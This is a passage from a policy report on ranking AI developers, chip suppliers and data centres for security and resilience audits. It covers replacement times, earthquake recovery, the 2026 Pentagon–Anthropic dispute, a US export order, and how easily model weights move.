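Suppose each hospital would lose 1 unit a day without Hazel's model and would need 40 days to test and approve another, for a total loss of 12,000 units. Maple's 5,000 business customers would also lose 1 unit a day each without Maple, but they could switch to a rival in two days, so their total loss would be 10,000 units. Nobody would lose much if Rowan closed. An auditor worried about stoppages should therefore audit Hazel first, but none of the rules in force would require that audit. The EU AI Act would require Hazel to document its model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy, but not to undergo an audit. If its model were built only for medicine, it would not even count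 as a foundation model under the state laws, whatever its size.

The ranking changes for theft. A thief would want Maple's weights or Rowan's, and Rowan's may be easier to take. The computation thresholds correctly cover both companies, but because Rowan's revenue is low, the states excuse it from publishing a framework and Illinois also excuses it from an audit. Removing the revenue test only for weight security requirements would fix this, and Rowan could still avoid the longer reports.

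Of the rules and proposals in the table, only SAFE-AI would certainly bring an auditor to Hazel, and it would do so whether or not hospitals used Hazel. Hazel would be in Tier 2, where the largest models use a thousand times as much computation as the smallest. Many other developers in that tier would be ones no hospital uses, and SAFE-AI has no rule for deciding which developers to visit first.

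### The case for simple thresholds

A threshold for training computation is still a good starting point. California requires its technology department to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training computation does fairly well on all three criteria. Developers plan their training runs in advance, and a cloud provider or chip supplier can help confirm how much computing they used.

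A test of dependence would do much worse. Hazel may not know which hospitals use its model through another company's software, and the number could change every week. Officials would have to collect data from thousands of customers before deciding whether to regulate one developer. A vague test would also give officials more freedom to favour or punish particular companies. This is also a serious objection to the secret federal threshold.

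Thresholds keep the burden off small firms, as California's legislators intended. The cost to small firms was the main reason the Pentagon suspended its certification requirement. A computation threshold low enough to include Hazel would also cover many developers whose failure would harm very few people.

Gaming the threshold doesn't seem to be a large problem at the frontier either. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid the state laws, but its model would be weaker than its rivals' models, and avoiding the paperwork is unlikely to be worth that. A company that is some way behind the frontier and expects to cross the threshold only slightly would be more tempted to stop short.

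A practical approach is to use computation or tested capability to choose developers for audits of weight security, and to find companies like Hazel through their customers. A health regulator could require hospitals to record which models they rely on for urgent decisions, much as EU banks record their technology contracts. An auditor sent to Hazel on that basis would examine whether someone could tamper with the model unnoticed and how the hospitals would cope if it stopped working, and would spend little time on the risk of espionage.

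## Chip suppliers and the time it takes to replace them

The laws that single out AI developers mostly don't cover the companies that make their chips, and several of those companies would take years to replace. An AI accelerator, a chip for training and running large models, depends on at least seven kinds of supplier. A typical accelerator from Nvidia, the American chip designer, shows which kinds have the fewest suppliers.

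### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the accelerator and its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, but owns no chip factory. AMD, Google and Amazon design rival accelerators. Customers who switch have to adapt software they tuned for Nvidia's chips. Market shares are a poor guide to how replaceable Nvidia is, because Google and Amazon mostly use or rent out their own chips instead of selling them.

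A factory uses light to print the design onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* names Canon and Nikon as its main competitors, but only in an older technology. ASML sold 327 lithography machines of all kinds in 2025, and a standard EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML itself depends on a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, for all its optics, according to the blog longform.social.

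The factory also needs machines that coat the wafers with a light-sensitive material and develop the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron has over 90% of the world market for these machines, and close to 100% for the most advanced chips, according to a consultant quoted in News On Japan's *Will Kumamoto Quake Drive Overseas Chipmakers Away?* It makes them in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. A government that ranked only well-known AI companies would leave out Tokyo Electron.

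TSMC then makes the chip. It had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures include older types of chip, so TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but Nvidia would have to redesign its accelerator for their production methods.

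Building another factory takes two to three years, even for TSMC. It began building its first Kumamoto plant in 2022 and started commercial production at the end of 2024, according to Mint's *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion*. It began building a second, more advanced plant there in 2025, with production due in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). A rival would also have to raise the money. TSMC invested $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is over three times Samsung's contract chipmaking revenue for all of 2025, based on figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

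The accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply most of it. In the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, Samsung had 38% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

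Revenue shares can mislead an auditor about how much AI developers depend on a memory supplier. SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39% to 26% in the year to mid-2026, although it still sold more HBM than anyone else, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Its share fell partly because ordinary memory became more expensive while HBM became cheaper. A ranking by revenue would have moved SK hynix down even though AI developers did not depend on it any less. China's CXMT is growing quickly, but mainly in ordinary memory.

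Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work for the accelerators it makes, and a few other companies can do some of it. Brackett describes advanced packaging as a bottleneck for American chipmaking. The Pentagon estimates that 98% of all chip assembly, packaging and testing takes place outside the United States, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). A chip made in Arizona may therefore have to cross the Pacific for packaging.

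Finally, a cloud provider or developer installs the accelerator in a data centre, which many companies can do.

| Step | Capable suppliers | Leader | Time to replace the leader | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Several | Nvidia, United States | 2 years | Several alternatives |
| EUV lithography machines | 1 | ASML, Netherlands | 10 years | Sole source |
| Coating machines | Barely more than 1 | Tokyo Electron, Japan | 5 years | Single source |
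| Fabrication | 3 | TSMC, Taiwan | 3 years | Single source for a given design |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK hynix, South Korea | 2 years | Several necessary sources |
| Advanced packaging | A few | TSMC, Taiwan | 18 months | Single source for many designs |
| Data centre | Many | Varies by customer | 1 month | Several alternatives |

The three-year figure for fabrication is based on TSMC's building times in Japan. The other times are rough guesses, and the ten years for EUV could be much too high or much too low. Memory counts as "several necessary sources" because demand already exceeds what the three companies can make, so losing any one of them would cause a shortage.

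### How replacement time changes the ranking

The next table shows harm per month multiplied by the months needed to replace each supplier, as in the Alder and Birch example. The harm figures are invented. Losing a cloud provider does the most harm at first because its customers' services stop at once. Losing the maker of lithography machines does less because factories can keep using the machines they have, though they can't expand.

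| Supplier lost | Harm per month | Months to replace | Total harm | Harm in the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chip factory company | 6 | 36 | 216 | 144 |
| Packaging company | 6 | 18 | 108 | 108 |
| Memory maker | 3 | 24 | 72 | 72 |
| Lithography maker | 2 | 120 | 240 | 48 |
| Coating-machine maker | 2 | 60 | 120 | 48 |
| Chip designer | 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

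The cloud provider has the highest monthly harm but the lowest total harm. Ranked by total harm, the lithography maker moves to the top and the coating-machine maker comes third, ahead of the packaging and memory suppliers. Any ranking that gives replacement time a lot of weight changes in roughly this way.

However, the lithography maker would lose first place to the chip factory company if replacing it took eight years instead of ten, because its total would fall to 192. The calculation also gives harm nine years from now the same weight as harm next month, and it leaves out the possibility that somebody finds another way to make the chips in the meantime. Counting only the first two years puts fabrication and packaging, both supplied by TSMC, at the top. This two-year ranking seems more useful because audit programmes seldom plan a decade ahead.

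### Recovery after earthquakes

A chip factory that closes for only a week does not need to be replaced. For example, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025 hit southern Taiwan, where TSMC makes 3- and 5-nanometre chips, which were then its most advanced. Production was back to normal within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

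TSMC (2025) found no structural damage from the quake but had to scrap some unfinished wafers. It estimated its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), roughly 0.6% of the revenue it expected that quarter. According to Taipei Times (2025), it did not disclose how many wafers it lost. The quake did more damage than a stronger one the previous April, which cost TSMC NT$3 billion, because it struck the site that makes the advanced chips.

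The effect on customers is also hard to measure. TSMC lowered its revenue forecast for the quarter to the bottom of its earlier range, but kept its full-year outlook. Advanced chips typically take months to produce, so a customer whose wafers were scrapped could have waited much longer than the few days the factory needed to restart.

A magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto on July 28, 2026. TSMC's plant there restarted the same evening and returned to its previous output on August 3, according to Toyo Keizai's *震度7の熊本地震の揺れで示された半導体産業の耐震力* (2026). The plant makes older types of chip, so the stoppage barely affected the supply of accelerators. Tokyo Electron also expected both its Kumamoto plants to be in full production on August 3, according to Now Finance's *熊本地震丨晶片廠逐步復工 東京威力科創明全面復產*. Sony expected its nearby plant to recover fully by mid-August, whereas it had needed three and a half months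 after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake.

The companies credited the improvement to preparation. Tokyo Electron had strengthened its buildings and worked on its supply chain, and Sony had installed a system that predicts ground movement. An auditor can check such preparations before a disaster by looking at how a plant anchors its machines, whether its gas pipes can flex, and when staff last practised a restart.

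The plan should also cover who will repair the machines. Toyo Keizai notes that few engineers can check lithography machines after an earthquake, and that checking even one takes time. If several factories stop at once, some will have to wait for the same engineers. An estimate based on how long one factory took to recover from an accident may therefore be too short for a regional disaster.

If the chip manufacturer in the table recovered in a week, its score would fall from 216 to about 1.5, well below the cloud provider's 10. Auditors need to score each scenario separately, using repair time for an earthquake like those TSMC has survived and replacement time for a war or blockade that permanently closes its factories. They can learn little about the second case from recent earthquakes.

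### Tampering and what an audit could check

The ranking would be different for tampering. ASML would be near the top for loss of supply, but it would be hard to hide a backdoor in a chip through the machine that prints it. The designer matters much more, because if someone altered Nvidia's design, every chip made from it would have the flaw. A thief with the company's signing keys could also send malicious firmware to accelerators already in data centres. Factories, packaging plants and shippers come next, because their staff handle the chips.

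The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out controls, adapted from NIST, for developers and data-centre operators to use when checking their hardware suppliers. The right-hand column lists possible ways for an outside auditor to test each control.

| Control | What the buyer must do | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier inventory | Record each supplier, its products and its criticality | Whether the list matches invoices and delivery records |
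| Supplier reviews | Assess all suppliers continuously against the same criteria, including security and resilience | Whether two reviewers give one supplier similar marks |
| Requirements for subcontractors | Pass security terms down the chain and examine dependencies as far as fourth- and fifth-party suppliers | Whether a sample of subcontracts contains the terms |
| Tests before acceptance | Test a sample of accelerators | Whether the tests work on a chip with a known fault |
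| Physical inspection | X-ray critical parts, analyse their materials and test them electrically, before first use and periodically | Whether staff inspected parts after a supplier moved its factory |
| Tamper protection | Require chip providers to protect accelerators during design, manufacture and assembly | Who can change the design files or sign firmware |

The acceptance tests cover three features. The server's main processor must be unable to read the accelerator's protected memory. The accelerator must give another machine valid cryptographic proof of what it is and what it is running, a process called attestation. It must also reject firmware without a valid signature.

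These tests show whether the security features work, but a chip with a hidden backdoor could pass all three. The tests are also limited by sampling, and the standard does not set a sample size. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 accelerators and an attacker has altered 100 of them. Even with a test that always spots an altered chip, checking 50 chips would give only about a 40% chance of finding one. Checking 300 would raise the chance to 95%, but if the attacker had altered only five chips, it would be about 14%. Sampling works best against widespread tampering, so it should be combined with controls on who handles the chips between the factory and the server.

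Current products would fail some of the stricter requirements. In Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on the server's main processor, while the standard requires the accelerator to control them itself. Commercial security designs also usually don't cover physical attacks. Designers have to build such features into the silicon, so buyers can't add them at delivery. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise buyers to negotiate them while the chip is still being designed. An audit of a chip designer would be most useful at the same stage.

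Recovery time depends on where the tampering is. A company can replace compromised firmware fairly quickly once it has found the problem. If the backdoor is in the silicon, the company needs new chips and has to join the queue at TSMC.

### What the Pentagon knows about its lower-tier suppliers

All these rankings depend on officials knowing who the suppliers are, but GAO's 2025 report on foreign suppliers found that the Pentagon often doesn't know. The government's main procurement database lists the United States as the origin of almost all the $1.3 billion in microcircuits that the Pentagon bought directly from 2020 to 2024. Some did come from accredited domestic suppliers, but the database leaves out parts inside other products, and the Pentagon estimates that 88% of all chip production takes place overseas.

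The Pentagon has examined the F-35 fighter's suppliers most closely. After five years, officials knew the country of origin for the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the aircraft's 40,000 parts. They estimated that they had this information for less than 10% of all the companies that supply components and raw materials for those parts. It was Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, that reported Chinese magnets in the aircraft, in 2023 and 2024.

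The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts and supplies for the armed forces, had about as little success asking suppliers as DCMA had with its questionnaire. It approached 63 companies, and 37 agreed to help, but only five had given complete answers. Commercial tools that map supply chains from shipping records and other public data are no substitute, because the Air Force found three of them to be only 60% to 70% accurate. The tools missed some suppliers and reported risks that did not exist.

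These gaps make lower-tier suppliers rank too low. Suppose four companies each supply AI servers to five military programmes, 20 programmes in all, and every server uses memory from the same manufacturer. With complete records, the memory maker would rank first, with 20 programmes against five for each server company. If officials had recorded only a tenth of the links to lower-tier suppliers, it would appear in about two programmes and rank last.

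DCMA's old rule of giving the worst mark for missing data would not help with unknown companies, because they are not in the table at all. The ranking also favours whatever officials already watch. The Pentagon's map of the MQ-9 Reaper drone's suppliers covered three tiers below the prime contractor and found suppliers mainly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper study found Chinese involvement further down. Brackett sees a similar bias in chip policy, which concentrates on the most advanced processors and neglects FPGAs, chips that customers can reprogram and that both defence systems and AI services use.

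GAO recommended that the Pentagon test contract terms requiring suppliers to disclose where their parts come from, and the Pentagon agreed. Officials disagree about the cost. Some say companies already have the information in their inventory software, while others expect it to be expensive, especially if the Pentagon adds the requirement to existing contracts. A Pentagon advisory board suggests starting with new contracts for high-risk parts, which would be a cheap way to find out how much disclosure costs.

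Suppliers that report forbidden parts also need protection. One official told GAO that F-35 production stopped for six months at a time over the Chinese magnets, and that payments to the contractor stopped too. Other companies that find a forbidden part may hesitate to report it for fear of the same losses. The Pentagon could limit penalties for companies that come forward, and let subcontractors report directly to the government so that they don't have to reveal trade secrets to their customers.

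Visits can also reveal problems that don't appear in paperwork. On a tour of the F-35 assembly line, officials noticed robotic arms from a German manufacturer that now had a Chinese owner. They investigated and found a cybersecurity weakness, and Lockheed Martin disconnected the robots from the internet.

### Suppliers on foreign territory

TSMC, ASML, SK hynix and Tokyo Electron all have their main operations outside the United States, so American officials would have the same trouble inspecting them as DCMA had with its foreign sites in 2007. Even a willing supplier has reasons to restrict access. TSMC, for example, makes chips for competing companies, and an auditor working for one might see another's designs.

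Customers can write audit rights into their contracts, but their bargaining power varies. ASML's two largest customers provided 38% of its sales in 2025, so it would probably take their requests seriously, even though they have nowhere else to buy EUV machines. TSMC's advanced production lines were full in mid-2026, so a small customer that insisted on an inspection might lose its production slot.

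A joint audit would be easier for both the supplier and its customers. Several customers could appoint one independent auditor, who would visit once and give each customer only the findings that concern it. The NIST controls behind the SL5 standard allow independent reviewers and shared results. The customers would have to agree on what to check, and the supplier would have to trust the auditor with everyone's secrets.

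Allied governments could also inspect companies on their own territory and exchange the results. British and EU financial supervisors have agreed to coordinate their inspections of technology suppliers in this way. The Dutch government already decides where ASML may export its EUV machines, so it knows the company better than a foreign inspector would. Allies might negotiate a common checklist for chip suppliers through the State Department's Pax Silica initiative, which coordinates allied policy on semiconductors and critical minerals. A government may be reluctant to report weaknesses in a company it is proud of, so the other countries should be able to send observers.

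Governments can reduce their dependence on suppliers they still cannot audit. From 2020 to 2024, the Pentagon committed about $6.5 billion to 828 projects through programmes it uses to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers of goods from chemicals to rocket motors. That is less than a sixth of what TSMC invested in nine months, so such a budget could not pay for a rival to TSMC.

Persuading TSMC to build elsewhere is more realistic, but the location matters. Its advanced plant in Kumamoto should keep some production going if a blockade cuts off Taiwan, but it will be in the same prefecture as Tokyo Electron's coating-machine factories, and one severe earthquake could stop both.

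Large customers can also keep spare accelerators. A six-month stock would cover a disruption like the one in January 2025 many times over, but it would run out long before anyone could build a new factory. The chips would also lose value in storage as better ones appeared.

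## AI capability that is not tied to a fixed site

An AI model is a file that can run in any data centre with enough suitable chips, whereas a chip factory is fixed in place. In March 2026, drone attacks knocked out data centres used by cloud customers in the Gulf. That same month, the Pentagon began removing a model it relied on, although every data centre that ran the model was intact. In June, a government order cut off access to two more models overnight. A ranking of sites could have helped with the first loss but not the other two.

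### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian missiles and drones struck targets in and around Dubai. 404 Media reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) at first said only that "objects" had hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The next day, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a drone landing near a site in Bahrain had damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware could not establish whether Iran had aimed at AWS.

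About 60 services failed or slowed down. The most important ones listed by The National (2026) include rented computers (EC2), file storage (S3), several databases and the web console that customers use to control the other services. These are general computing services, but an AI application needs most of them to run.

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites meant to back one another up. The UAE region had three zones, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes took out two of them at once, defeating the standard recovery plans. Those plans work for a local fire or power cut, but a war can reach every site in a region.

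AWS shifted some computing work to other regions, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region a second time. On March 24 AWS said the disruption was continuing and that it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere in the world, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

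It is harder to say how long recovery took. Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS warned at the start that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, which is too vague to use in a ranking. A single repair time would also be misleading. AWS leaves it to customers to keep copies in distant regions, and those who had them could restart elsewhere without waiting for repairs.

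Suppose 100 companies used the damaged sites, and each lost 1 unit a day until it was running again. Eighty had a recent copy in Europe and switched to it in two days, so they lost 160 units in total. The other 20 had no copy and waited 30 days, so they lost 600. Those 20 companies would bear almost four-fifths of the total loss, and an auditor who inspected only the data centre would not know which companies they were.

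The auditor should ask how far apart the backup sites are and whether customers have ever restarted their work in another region. The law can also limit where customers move their work, since a bank that must keep its data in the UAE can't simply move to Frankfurt.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI provider in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*.

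In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that a supplier inserts itself into the chain of command when it restricts the lawful use of a critical capability, according to Fortune (2026).

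On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, the president told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which he formally adopted on March 3 under two separate laws.

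Anthropic sued under both, and the courts disagreed:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach Claude Gov through a back door after deployment. It conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.
- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

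The two laws are worded differently, which explains much of the disagreement. The appeals court did not dispute that the California law required a bad motive, but held that the law before it did not, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both laws.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and contract work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still undecided on November 20. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant it because the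 court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government was also expected to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Judge Lin found it telling that Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential rather than dangerous. This is a fair point about what officials really feared, especially since they kept negotiating with the company after the designation. In a ranking, though, a provider can be both essential and dangerous, because one that everyone depends on does more damage if it turns out to be untrustworthy.

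The designation also came after Anthropic had passed the government's security checks. DCSA had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had approval for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work. Those checks covered the company's ability to protect secrets, so nobody could have used them to predict a contract dispute between the company and the government.

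### Seven months to replace a model

Hegseth allowed six months for the switch, until August 27. A March 6 memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days from that date, which moved the deadline to September 2. A nearly identical memo on April 2 moved it to September 29, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. Davies could grant exemptions, but only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

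Within days of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had begun replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the switch, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Some Pentagon staff delayed switching because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Developers complained that they would lose the AI agents they had built on Claude. Maven, the Palantir system the military uses for intelligence and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of it.

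*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account unless Maven's main workflows moved early and some smaller ones did not. Michael had reason to understate the difficulty of the switch, while people who liked Claude had reason to exaggerate it.

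February 27 to October 5 is 220 days, or just over seven months. In March the head of a defence software contractor warned that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon beat that estimate across the whole department, partly because engineers had already started installing other companies' models by then. Even so, seven months is a long time when several rivals sell a similar product. Staff also had to rewrite prompts, rebuild agents and get the new systems approved, which was harder than switching models.

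A developer that takes seven months to replace would rank well below a chip factory company that might take three years, if the ranking were by replacement time. But the Pentagon had a big advantage, because Claude kept working during the switch. Suppose an organisation's AI work is worth 1 unit a day and it moves the work to a new model at a steady rate over 220 days. If the old model stopped on the first day, half the work would be waiting on average, and the organisation would lose about 110 units. If the old model ran until each task had moved, the organisation would lose nothing from the interruption, though its staff would still have to do all the rebuilding.

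Claude may have kept working partly because of where the copies were. Once Claude Gov was deployed, Anthropic had no access to it and couldn't see how the Pentagon used it. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic also offered to help with the transition. A customer that reaches a model only through the developer's own servers would have less protection if the relationship broke down.

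Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the supplier could have fallen behind its rivals. Testing a second model earlier would have shortened the switch. It would also have lowered Anthropic's criticality under the Pentagon's own rules, which exclude untested substitutes.

Contractors also have trouble finding out where they use Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that some contracts may require companies to identify and report direct and indirect use of Anthropic's products on government work. A contractor may have bought a program from a firm that built it on Claude without disclosing this. Chip suppliers' suppliers are hard to identify for the same reason, and software has no parts stamped with a country of origin.

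### An export order without notice

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI.

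The government cited national security and a flaw it thought adversaries could use to bypass the model's safeguards. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic disagreed about the flaw and said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern. Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to avoid accidentally breaking the order.

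Customers had no time to find a replacement. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, so De Mooy's count of 19 days includes both the first day and the last. Customers who had built something on Fable 5 in its first three days could probably go back to what they had used the week before. The same order would have been much more disruptive after a year of use.

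Running the model on several clouds did not help customers, because the order applied wherever it ran. They needed a fallback model from another developer. Customers outside the United States might also want one from outside American jurisdiction, since an order could cover several American companies at once. RUSI warns that allies saw from the episode how quickly they could lose access to a frontier model, and expects more countries to build their own or adopt open-weight models.

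An auditor could have found in advance that Anthropic was unable to separate foreign users from Americans reliably. With that ability, Anthropic might have kept the service running for the Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Checking nationality reduces users' privacy, and many developers would rather not do it. But auditors could test whether a company can cut off one group of users without cutting off the rest, which would also be useful after an account is hacked or a password leaks.

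### Why a model is easy to move

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would copy it in about 27 minutes. The times below assume the connection runs at full speed throughout, which real connections rarely do.

| Speed of connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
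| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would halve these times. A thief could also carry the whole model out on a portable drive. But if a developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding its weights to 1 megabit a second, copying the model over the network would take about six months, leaving the developer far more time to notice.

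A copy of a model's weights is useless without computers to run it. Holding 2 terabytes of weights takes at least 11 accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and those would serve only a small number of users. A commercial service needs thousands of accelerators, so whether a model can move in an emergency depends mainly on how much computing capacity is available elsewhere.

Suppose a developer runs its model at four equal sites, each able to handle 100 units of work. If each site is 75% full and one burns down, the other three can take over all its work. If each is 90% full, the total demand is 360 units and the remaining capacity is 300, so the three sites can't handle a sixth of the work. An auditor could learn more from the utilisation records than from a recovery plan in which the developer states that it will move the work.

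A developer that rents from several cloud providers can keep its models running when one provider fails. Since November 2025, customers have been able to get Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These clouds use different chips, so the developer has to adapt and test its software for each. The arrangement also exposes the developer to weaknesses in three companies' systems.

Training is harder to spread across sites than serving because the chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the weights. If two sites had to exchange 2 terabytes after every step over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the exchanges alone would take five years over a run of 100,000 steps. Exchanging updates only every 500 steps would cut that to under four days, though the model might learn less well. With a 10-terabit-per-second connection, exchanging updates after every step would take about two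 days in total.

Companies are trying to spread training across several sites. In November 2025 Microsoft described how it would link new data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin by a dedicated network so that they could train models together, but this plan still depends on two enormous, fixed sites. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released a model with 32 billion weights that it had trained further on computers scattered around the world. That model was much smaller than the leading ones, so it does not show that anybody could train a frontier model this way.

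Openly released weights are the most mobile form of AI capability because anyone can download them. According to RUSI, Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. If Alibaba closed, Singapore could keep using its copy but would lose future versions, fixes and support, so the harm would grow gradually.

Auditing the developer of an open model for weight theft makes little sense, since the weights are already public. Tampering is the bigger concern, so an auditor could check how the developer guards its training data and whether users can verify that the file they downloaded is the one the developer released. No government could withdraw the model as the United States withdrew Fable 5. A foreign hospital could therefore keep using it, but a model that turned out to be dangerous would also remain available.

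### What stays in place

The computers are much harder to move than the model weights. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, at an assumed 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling, would draw 150 megawatts. Its owner could send the weights to another continent within hours, but would need the same amount of power and another 100,000 chips there to replace the cluster. If chip factories are fully booked, the replacement chips could take a year or more to arrive.

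A developer can therefore depend heavily on one site even though its models can run in many. Losing its largest training cluster might not interrupt its service but could delay its next model by months. Audits of stoppages should cover both service interruptions and delays to new models, and estimate the harm from each separately. The proposal to make large AI data centres an infrastructure sector would help most where a developer depends on one site, because it focuses on buildings, power and water.

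Skilled staff are somewhere in between. An engineer can work from another office, but the few people who know how to restart a failed training run or repair a damaged model may be hard to replace. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, which showed that a company could lose the use of part of its staff even if its offices and computers were untouched. An auditor could ask which tasks only one or two people can perform, and whether a single change in immigration or export rules could stop those people from doing them.

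Because of these differences, simply deleting the site-related factors from the Pentagon's 2007 score, which put the invented developer half a point ahead of the chip supplier, is too crude. The location of a developer's main cluster still matters for training and power, though the local population and the number of local jobs probably don't.

### More copies and more thieves

Every extra copy of the weights makes it less likely that a developer loses them all, and more likely that somebody steals one. In the next table, each copy is assumed to have a 5% chance of being destroyed and a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others.

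| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 9.6% |

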